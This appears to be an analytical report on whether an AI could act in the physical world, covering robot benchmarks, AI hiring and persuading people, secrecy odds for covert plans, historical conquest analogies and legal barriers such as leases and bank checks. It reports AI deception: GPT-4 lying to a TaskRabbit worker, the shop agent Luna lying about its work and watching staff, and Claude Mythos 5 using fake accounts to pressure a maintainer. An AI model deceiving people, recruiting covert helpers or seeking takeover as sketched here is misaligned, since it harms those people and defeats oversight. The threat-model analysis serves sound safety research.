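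*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the position of the arms, and replied with a target position for each gripper. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. The success rate was 19.3% for the best of 40 trained control programs and 0.9% for GPT-5.5 with the same set-up as Astra.

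The average conceals very large differences between tasks:

| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation with blocks | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra tended to do well when the hard part of a task was understanding the request, and badly when it was moving precisely or continuously. In one attempt to build a block tower, it knocked over the blocks already in place while reaching for the next one. On 340 matched attempts, showing it a demonstration with images lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may add little when execution is the problem, but they did not test this. They also stopped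 their trials on real robots because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.

Real robots show a similar pattern. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on 16 household tasks, with three attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts at tasks that needed only a good grip and careful placing, such as hanging a hat on a rack. It succeeded in 10 of 21 attempts at tasks that also required controlling force, such as pulling out a drawer or handling jelly without crushing it. It failed all 12 attempts at the four tasks that required letting go and gripping again without losing progress, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. These are small samples from one kind of two-fingered gripper, and a gripper that could rotate without letting go would make the bottle cap easier.

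More thinking can make up for some of this clumsiness. On RoboLab, another simulated test, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a success rate of 57.1% for Astra with the standard amount of thinking and 69.2% with ten times as much, against 42.9% for the best trained program. But that is a small gain for so much more thinking, and extra thinking doesn't help everywhere. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) covers 164 tasks in five benchmarks and finds Astra well behind trained programs on one of the benchmarks, RoboCasa GR1. In a pilot study with real robot arms, *VICTR* (2026) finds that Astra was already a capable planner and that physical execution limited its performance.

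### Two months later

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, more than doubled its predecessor's score on Ember-0, a test with real robots run by the robotics company XDOF. The test has 16 tasks for a robot with two arms, each repeated 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% two months before. The new model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

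Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar jump across many tests. Its index of robot capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. The index is based on the odds that the best control program beats an older one. Going from a 10% chance to a 50% chance is a ninefold rise in odds, so the increase does not mean that robots now finish nine times as many tasks. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

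Trained programs are improving too. By December a specialised model from the company Manifold AI led the RoboDojo simulation with a score of 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). An AI could also combine the two approaches by doing the planning itself and leaving the movements to a trained program.

In late November the organisers of Robots' Last Exam published ten scenarios from real jobs, including making milk tea and working a till. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation.

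Speed is another problem. Williams notes that the first Astra had to pause for seconds at a time between movements, and that it is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depends on a distant data centre stops if it loses its connection, unless it also carries a smaller model. Controlling a body this way also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100 calls to the model for a single attempt, so each of a million robots would need much of the capacity of at least one copy. Playground projects from three months of data that, if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, in minutes and for about $12 each. At that price, a person would usually still be cheaper for a job like unfolding a T-shirt.

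Models can also behave worse when they control a robot than when they discuss one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first in text and then with a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. But errors like these would make owners slower to put an AI in charge of machines near people, even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone.

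### Laboratories

Laboratories are easier for an AI to work in than kitchens, because much of their equipment already takes instructions from a computer and handles standard plates and tubes. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), by Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4. Coscientist searched the literature, chose reagents and wrote the code that made a liquid-handling robot carry out two well-known kinds of reaction. People carried the plates between instruments but made none of the decisions.

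In a larger example from February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside living cells, using the results of each round to plan the next. This cut the cost of production by about 40%. Staff still did the technicians' work of preparing the reagents, loading and unloading the machines, and improving the protocols.

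Connecting equipment to an AI used to take custom software for each instrument. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which is meant to provide a common method. *Anthropic's model allows AI agents to control physical devices* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the standard lets agents run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel, for work ranging from drug experiments to adjusting the lasers in quantum computers. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it works with any company's model, though only a handful of companies have access so far. If many laboratories adopt it, one AI could work in all of them without anyone building a robot. But each laboratory would have to give the AI access, and someone would still have to restock supplies.

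### Military machines

Armed forces have more reason than other owners to give an AI control of their machines quickly, because they fear that an enemy will do it first. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

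The plan puts people in charge of an organisation and does not give one AI control of every drone. But a single command concentrates control. If it later used one model to direct many of its machines, a fault or hostile purpose in that model could affect all of those machines at once.

Even so, an AI with a million armed drones could not do everything a million people can. The drones could destroy a power station but not run one, and they need people to charge, load and repair them. The AI could use threats to make people do some of this work.

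### How long it would take to build enough

If today's machines are too few, the next question is how quickly someone could make more. Suppose there are *R* robots, the number doubles every *D* years, and an AI needs *N*. The time to get there is

*t* = *D* × log₂(*N*/*R*)

A thousandfold increase requires about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one doubling a quarter. The table applies the formula to the figures above, treating one year's shipments of humanoid robots as the starting stock. Its seven-year doubling time is roughly the recent one for industrial robots.

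| Start and target | Doublings | Seven years each | One year each | Three months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 humanoids to 1 million | 6.3 | 44 years | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 million industrial robots to one per worker | 9.5 | 66 years | 9.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 13,000 humanoids to one per worker | 18.1 | 127 years | 18 years | 4.5 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting number. Starting with twice as many humanoids as the table assumes would bring each target forward by only one doubling time.

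Robot makers expect much slower growth than the faster columns show. The International Federation of Robotics forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year. But this is expected demand for machines that mostly do one job. A robot that could do most of what a worker does would attract much more investment.

Tom Davidson, by then at the research group Forethought, and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that growth could become far faster. They expect AI to begin by directing people in physical work. Robots would then replace the people, and robot factories would build more robot factories. They estimate that such factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking. They think very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

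Production has doubled every year before, at least for a while. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years. It converted car factories and hired millions of people, and a government at war paid for it. New AI computing capacity has recently been doubling even faster, every nine months. Davidson and Hadshar's rate is therefore plausible for one product that takes resources from the rest of the economy. The rate is much harder to sustain once the product is a large part of the economy, because its suppliers then have to double their output as well.

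The supply of rare-earth magnets gives a rough idea of when robot production would run short of materials. If each humanoid needs 3 kilograms of them for its motors, and the world makes about 200,000 tonnes a year, there would be enough for about 67 million humanoids a year, with none left for cars or wind turbines. Production that started at 13,000 a year and doubled annually would reach this limit after a little over twelve years. To keep doubling after that, the output of mines and refineries would have to double every year too, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. Engineers could design motors without these magnets, and a superintelligence might do so quickly, but the supply of gears, bearings and batteries would also limit production.

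This suggests that supply would do little to stop an AI from getting a million bodies, but could seriously delay one that needed a body for every worker in the world. The quarterly rate is much more doubtful at either scale, since a new factory usually takes more than three months just to build.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, was less sceptical about robots than its overall estimate of 0.4% suggests. That estimate was the product of ten probabilities. They included a 60% chance that people would invent cheap, good robots and produce them in large numbers by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and a 46% chance of a massive expansion of chips and power. Most of the pessimism came from other steps, such as a 16% chance that AI would become cheap enough to run. Some of those steps look much easier now, though the need to manufacture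 physical things remains.

Software can also spread faster than hardware. If a better control program came out tomorrow, every compatible robot could have it within days. The number of robots might therefore grow by 9% in a year while the number able to do general work grew much more. This growth would be limited by how many existing machines have the cameras, hands and mobility to use the program.

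### Machines that need human hands

An AI also depends on bodies simply to keep running. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of them.

Meta's experience gives some idea of how long a neglected data centre might last. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and the run needed significant manual intervention only three times. But 220 of the interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory. If each of those had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, and half of them in seven or eight years. These estimates are rough, because some faulty chips recover after a restart and older chips may fail more often.

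If an AI disabled human society, its power and cooling equipment would probably fail before its chips did. A broken pump or transformer can stop thousands of chips at once, and a power station needs fuel, inspections and repairs. Replacement chips come from factories that depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. The AI might keep running for days or for years, depending mostly on its power supply, but it could not maintain itself indefinitely.

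That is a problem for the last two steps of Karnofsky's argument, in which AIs acquire a safe site and build up equipment there. Even if nobody could switch the site off, somebody would have to repair it. Replacing a server means unscrewing parts, unplugging cables and plugging in new ones without breaking them. In the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra failed every attempt at unscrewing a nut or a bottle cap. GPT-6.2 Astra's rapid progress suggests that robots may soon do such work easily, but repairing a server is still far easier than running the factory that made its chips. Until machines can do both, an AI in a data centre needs human technicians to keep working there.

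## Acting through people

People can already do manual tasks such as unscrewing bottle caps, and about 3.6 billion of them work for a living. An AI that could get some of them to work for it would not have to wait for better robots. It could pay them, persuade them, or deceive them about who it is or what the work is for. AI systems have done all three on a small scale, nearly always with the backing of a company or research team.

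### The TaskRabbit worker

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could get help from people. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, and it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Joseph Cox reported in Vice that the worker asked, half joking, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, so it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer.

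This was weaker evidence that an AI could manipulate humans into serving it than many people thought. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical account based on the Center's own notes, reports that the researchers gave GPT-4 the task and a debit card with $250 on it. At first the task was only to get someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and send back the login. GPT-4 did this without having to lie about being a robot, because the worker never asked.

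Payment may have mattered more than the lie. The worker was doing a small paid job on a site for such jobs, and the lie removed a passing doubt. The test showed that an AI with someone else's money could hire a stranger for an errand. That was new in 2023, but it is much less than control over people.

### A market for renting people

Three years later, in February 2026, a company called RentAHuman opened a marketplace devoted to such hiring, where AI agents can search for people by skill and location, post tasks and pay when the work is done. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, includes the line "Give your AI a body" and advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but gives no count of completed jobs.

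The available evidence suggests that few jobs have been done this way. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on 20 February, when the company reported 539,000 registered workers. One listing can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings had 12,049 places in total. Workers had filled about 295 of those places, or 2.4%. (The paper at one point treats the 295 as listings, but its breakdown fits places much better.) Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. One of the researchers tried a job that involved following an Instagram page, sent in proof, and was never accepted or paid.

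Even the listings did not all come from AI. Requesters posted 99 of them through software connections meant for agents and the other 204 through the ordinary website. The 99 may include listings posted by people, who can also use the software connections, and they exclude any posted by agents working through a browser. By 31 May there were more listings, but *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that only 72 of 779 genuine tasks had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and those 72 came from 20 display names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty.

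Neither study could include private bookings, so the true number of jobs may be higher. It may also be close to zero. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the German newspaper Die Zeit found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles. This account is second-hand, and at least two listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's data do seem to have had workers.

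The people behind the agents are usually easy to find. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a company or developer has normally connected the agent to the site, and the tasks are small, such as checking that a shop exists. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for hire at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. No agent approached him. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

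This is poor evidence that AIs are directing large numbers of people, but it mostly leaves open whether people would accept the work. The 303 listings in February, with a median price of $25 per worker, drew almost 51,000 applications. The market lacked agents with money and a reason to spend it, and an AI equal to a million minds might have many such reasons.

Workers on the site also had little idea whom they were working for. The platform's data labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software connections. Workers could see the task but not its purpose, and some of the tasks were plainly dubious. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote simple screening rules that flagged 52 listings for things such as opening accounts for someone else or standing in for another person, and they judged only one to be a false alarm.

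### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs, the company that tested whether robots could deliver butter, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna also had a company credit card, a phone, email and access to the shop's security cameras, according to AI Directory. It chose the stock, set the prices, found painters on Yelp, advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time staff. It didn't tell the applicants that it was an AI.

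This is much closer to borrowing bodies than anything on RentAHuman, because two people turn up every day and do what the manager needs. But Fortune (2026) reports that their legal employer is Andon Labs, not Luna, and that the company guarantees their pay and legal protection. If Luna's instructions stopped making sense, the two workers could appeal to the humans who run the company, and they would still get paid. Fortune also reports that an agent at the company's café hired a barista by itself.

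Luna made mistakes in the staff rota and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident record with an AI-written summary, adds that Luna lied about what it had done, watched employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they would still need the lease and the credit card. A second shop would take another $100,000, however many copies of Luna were available to run it.

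### How persuasive AI is

An AI without much money might persuade people to help for free. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, from four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

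| Who did the persuading | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the topics, but none of the 275 people in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI. Its advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their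 views, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more. The AI's effect was roughly three times as large, though the amounts were tiny.

Most of this wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to give. An AI that relied on persuasion might have to keep persuading the same people, which a million copies could do if those people kept listening.

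*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines whether people would listen to an AI. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and voice, and 3,160 people used it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

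| Type of persuasion | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the message, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But lack of opportunity explains only part of the result. On a combined scale of three questions, the estimated effect on people who did see the message was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

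Users of the modified chatbot were also more likely to call it biased, and less willing to recommend it, than users of the unmodified one, although they used it about as much during the study. A company or an AI could push harder, but then more people would notice the bias. The researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions, so a model trained to persuade might do better.

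### From agreement to obedience

Giving away 21p of a windfall is a very weak form of obedience. Signing a petition is a slightly stronger one, because it requires a real name and email address. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, but it got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause.

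That is a reason not to treat the 21-point shift as a measure of power over people. It also suggests that an AI could get help more easily by finding people who are already willing and encouraging them than by converting others.

A few experiments test obedience more directly. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and people could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed, which cost them $1.20, and there was no penalty for breaking it. When they believed that ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when they believed that another person had set it.

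People evidently don't refuse to follow a pointless rule just because an AI made it. But in this study, university researchers showed participants the rule and paid them to take part, so much of ChatGPT's authority may have come from the researchers. An unknown agent that emailed the same rule to strangers would probably get a worse response.

People seem more reluctant to obey an AI when the request is wrong. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) bases its conclusion on four experiments with 1,701 people. The difference seems to be partly because people see less of a mind in an AI supervisor. Experiments with robots have had mixed results. In the research reviewed by *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people protested more when a robot told them to carry on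 with a tedious task than when a human did, and were less likely to accept punishment from a robot. Some experiments found that people complied more when a robot had more authority, and others found the reverse.

This reluctance would protect people only if they knew they were dealing with an AI. Luna's job applicants didn't know at first, and neither did the TaskRabbit worker. People might obey an AI that passed for a human manager as they would a human one, even when they should refuse.

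More than a billion people now use AI, so a widely used model is in contact with more people than any government rules, except India's and China's. But being in contact with people doesn't let the model command them. Most of them want help with an email or a recipe, and they can close the window. The average user would do almost nothing risky or expensive because a chatbot suggested it.

Averages can mislead here, because an AI looking for helpers would not need the average user. If one person in 100,000 were willing to do something serious for it, a billion users would include 10,000 such people. None of these experiments measures how common they are. The AI would also have to find them, and any wrong person it approached might report it. If it asked all billion users and one in a thousand reported it, there would be a million reports.

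### False names and front organisations

Deception can reduce that risk, because people cannot report what they don't know. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. It created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained the project. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

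Human attackers have used similar tactics. One spent about two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool found on a huge number of computers, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the volunteer was too slow. The attacker then added a hidden way to break into machines, which an engineer discovered in 2024. Pressuring one well-placed person can therefore affect far more of the world than persuading thousands of ordinary users. The tactic also suits an AI, because one model can run all the fake accounts and keep their stories consistent.

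A front organisation can do something similar with paid staff. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of Russian operators who ran a research centre in Latin America as a front. The local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Humans set up this organisation and chose its purpose, and ChatGPT was one of their tools. An AI could in principle take over the operators' role, but it would need someone to rent the office and sign the contracts, or a way to do so itself.

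### What a workforce costs

Suppose an AI has an account it can pay people from, and that it hires 10,000 workers at $25 an hour for an eight-hour day. The wages come to

10,000 × $25 × 8 = $2 million a day

or about $520 million over a year of 260 working days. Many companies spend more than that on wages. A million workers would cost $200 million a day, or $52 billion a year. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, so a workforce of that size is possible, but Walmart pays for it by selling things. An AI would also need a business that covered its costs, or an owner willing to lose a great deal of money.

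Besides wages, the AI would have to pay for workers' tools, insurance and workspace. It would save on management, because it could assign one copy of itself to each of 10,000 workers and still use only 1% of a million copies. No human company could afford a full-time manager for every employee. This much attention might make inexperienced workers much more useful, but workers might also hate being managed so closely, as Rogers disliked getting ten messages in a day.

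### How many people can keep a secret

If the work has to stay secret, numbers become a problem. Suppose each of *n* workers independently has a chance *p* of noticing what is going on and reporting it, and that one report is enough to end the plan. The chance that it survives is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each worker reports it | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
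| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each worker has a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, it is more likely than not to fail once it involves about 700 people. To use ten times as many people at the same overall risk, the AI has to make each of them about ten times less likely to report it.

The weakest assumption is that one report is enough. Police and journalists get plenty of strange stories and ignore many of them. Ten thousand workers, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, would produce ten reports on average. If nobody acted until the eleventh report, the plan would have about a 58% chance of surviving. It is also doubtful that workers would decide independently, because they talk to each other. One person's suspicion can spread through an office, or coworkers can reassure each other that the job is normal.

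The Manhattan Project gives some idea of how much secrecy is possible. Dividing up the work kept most of the project's workers from knowing what they were making, and the public didn't find out until August 1945. But some people had to understand the design, and Soviet spies learned about the project largely from a few scientists and technicians with access to the important parts. The project also had armed guards, wartime loyalty and a government behind it, none of which an AI acting in secret could count on.

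An AI often wouldn't need secrecy. Andon Labs invited reporters to see its shop, and a company doesn't have to hide that it is packing boxes or laying cables. Even a harmful plan might consist mostly of ordinary jobs, in which case *n* includes only the people who see something incriminating. Secrecy also matters less if the work ends before anyone can respond, or if the people who could stop it are the ones who ordered it. It matters most for the sort of human allies Karnofsky has in mind, who would hold property for AIs that people were trying to shut down. They would probably have to know what they were doing, so the chance of each one talking would be far above 0.1%.

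### Conquerors and their allies

Rulers have always acted mainly through other people, but soldiers obey a ruler partly because they expect other soldiers to obey. Similarly, people in the coin experiment were more likely to follow the rule when they expected others to follow it. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined an attempt to seize power. They had the offices and the chain of command, but troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI would start without even such offices, which weakens the argument, sometimes made, that its lack of hands hardly matters because rulers also act through other people.

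Conquerors who began as outsiders are a better comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed three of them in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a few ships and a few thousand men at most. Kokotajlo argues that a small group with somewhat better technology and cunning can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even if its members know little about the region and quarrel with each other. He concludes that an AI with few resources might do the same, but stresses that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

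Critics replied mainly by pointing to disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a huge number of people, including the new Aztec emperor. An epidemic had probably also killed an earlier Inca emperor, and his sons were fighting over the succession when Pizarro arrived. After objections from readers, including the researcher Matthew Barnett, Kokotajlo added that the lesson may hold only in times of chaos and disruption. This is a large concession, but his argument survives it, because smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and an AI might also appear during a war or a pandemic, or help cause one.

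Historians such as Matthew Restall also object that a few hundred Spaniards did not defeat the empire alone. Tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, above all from Tlaxcala, fought alongside Cortés at the siege of the capital, and they had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. This helps the case for AI in one way, because Cortés got most of his army by joining an existing conflict, and he paid few of these soldiers wages. An AI could look for similar conflicts, and it would be better placed to exploit them. Cortés depended on an interpreter, Malintzin, to speak with Indigenous leaders, whereas an AI could negotiate with all sides at once, each in its own language.

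But the Spaniards had bodies from the first day. They had steel swords, horses and cannon, and they could take an emperor hostage and show potential allies that they were useful in a fight. An AI would have to offer something else, such as money, advice or stolen secrets, and its allies might take these and then turn on it. The Tlaxcalans could have turned on Cortés in the summer of 1520, when he fled the capital after losing hundreds of men, but they took him in. Spanish ships then brought more soldiers and horses, which made him harder to get rid of. An AI's first human allies would know where its servers were and could cut the power.

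## Acting through accounts, contracts and legal standing

People who can't count on an ally's loyalty usually rely on a contract, which lets them sue if the ally takes the money and does nothing. An AI can't sue, because courts hear claims only from people and from organisations that the law treats as persons, such as companies. Someone else would have to own the money and bring the case.

The right to sue is one part of standing, and few people or organisations have every part. A child can own a house but can't vote. A company can own a house and sue, but can't vote or marry. An AI's position in 2026 is roughly this:

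| What standing lets a person do | In the AI's own name? | Through someone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Own property | No | Yes, if the owner lets the AI manage it |
| Sign contracts | No | Yes, it can agree to terms that bind its user |
| Sue | No | Only if a person or company has a claim and brings it |
| Have a job | No | Partly, since it can do the work but someone else gets the pay |
| Vote | No | No, though it can advise voters |
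| Hold office | No | Partly, if the office-holder follows its advice |
| Be believed | Often in conversation, but not under oath | Yes, if a person vouches for what it says |

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI "minister" called Diella to oversee public contracts. A decree made Rama responsible for it, so he still held the authority. A year earlier, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions, though he would have held the office himself. He won about 3% of the vote.

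Whether someone is believed depends only partly on the law. Courts and tax offices accept people's statements partly because they can punish those who lie. A witness risks prison, and an accountant risks losing a licence. An AI might be right more often than either of them, but it can't be punished in these ways.

### Renting a workshop

Suppose an AI has designed a machine and wants to rent a small workshop in an American city to build it. The landlord is ordinary and wants the rent paid on time.

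| Step | What it requires | Could the AI do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a workshop and write to the landlord | An email account | Yes |
| Look round it | A body, or someone with a camera | No |
| Apply | A name and a credit history | No: identity check |
| Sign the lease | A tenant | No: legal person |
| Pay the deposit | Usually a bank account | No: identity check |
| Insure the workshop | A policyholder | No: legal person |
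| Connect the electricity | A customer who can be billed | No: usually an identity or credit check |
| Collect the keys and take in deliveries | A body | No |
| Recover the deposit if the landlord keeps it | A claimant | No: legal person |

More intelligence would improve the AI's emails and perhaps get it a lower rent, but the lease would still need a legal person as the tenant. A company could fill that role, as Andon Labs did for the shop that its agent Luna manages. A person could also rent the workshop for the AI in their own name, but that person would then be the tenant and could keep the workshop for themselves.

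An AI equal to a million minds could rent all the workshops it had a use for through a single legal person with enough money and a good reputation, just as one company can lease thousands of shops. For property and contracts, then, the AI would mostly need to secure legal standing only once. Votes are different because the law gives one to each citizen. The AI would lack the million votes that a million people have, even if it controlled the largest company in the world.

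### Who is bound by an AI's promises

For decades, American law has allowed software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the terms. A federal law from 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it binds. If a company sets an AI to buy steel and the AI accepts an offer, the company has bought the steel.

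Lawyers use "agent" to mean a person who acts for another, and they do not count the AI as one. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

A small Canadian case from 2024 shows that a company using an AI can be held liable for what the AI says. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply after his flight for a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline denied liability. The tribunal took it to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

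Mistakes can cost much more. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trading firm that had gained from them, sued. Singapore's highest court sided with B2C2 in 2020. Because the programs had no knowledge of their own, the court considered what the programmer had known when writing the software. It found that the programmer had not been trying to exploit a mistake.

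That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules. It works less well for a modern AI, because its developer may not know what deals it will make. It is also unclear what should happen if a user tells an AI to spend at most $500 and it spends $5,000. The seller will say that the user chose to use the AI, while the user will say that it disobeyed. Either way, the AI owes nothing. That is convenient for an AI that works for a company, but a serious handicap for one that represents nobody, because a careful landlord will want someone to sue if the rent isn't paid.

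### Identity checks at banks

Since 2003, American banks have had to collect a name, an address and an identification number from anyone who opens an account, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. They must then check the customer's identity well enough to form a reasonable belief that they know who the customer is. The rules apply to a "person", which includes companies and trusts but not software.

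An AI cannot avoid these checks simply by using a company. The bank generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and also one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The company also needs a tax number, and the application has to name an individual as the responsible party.

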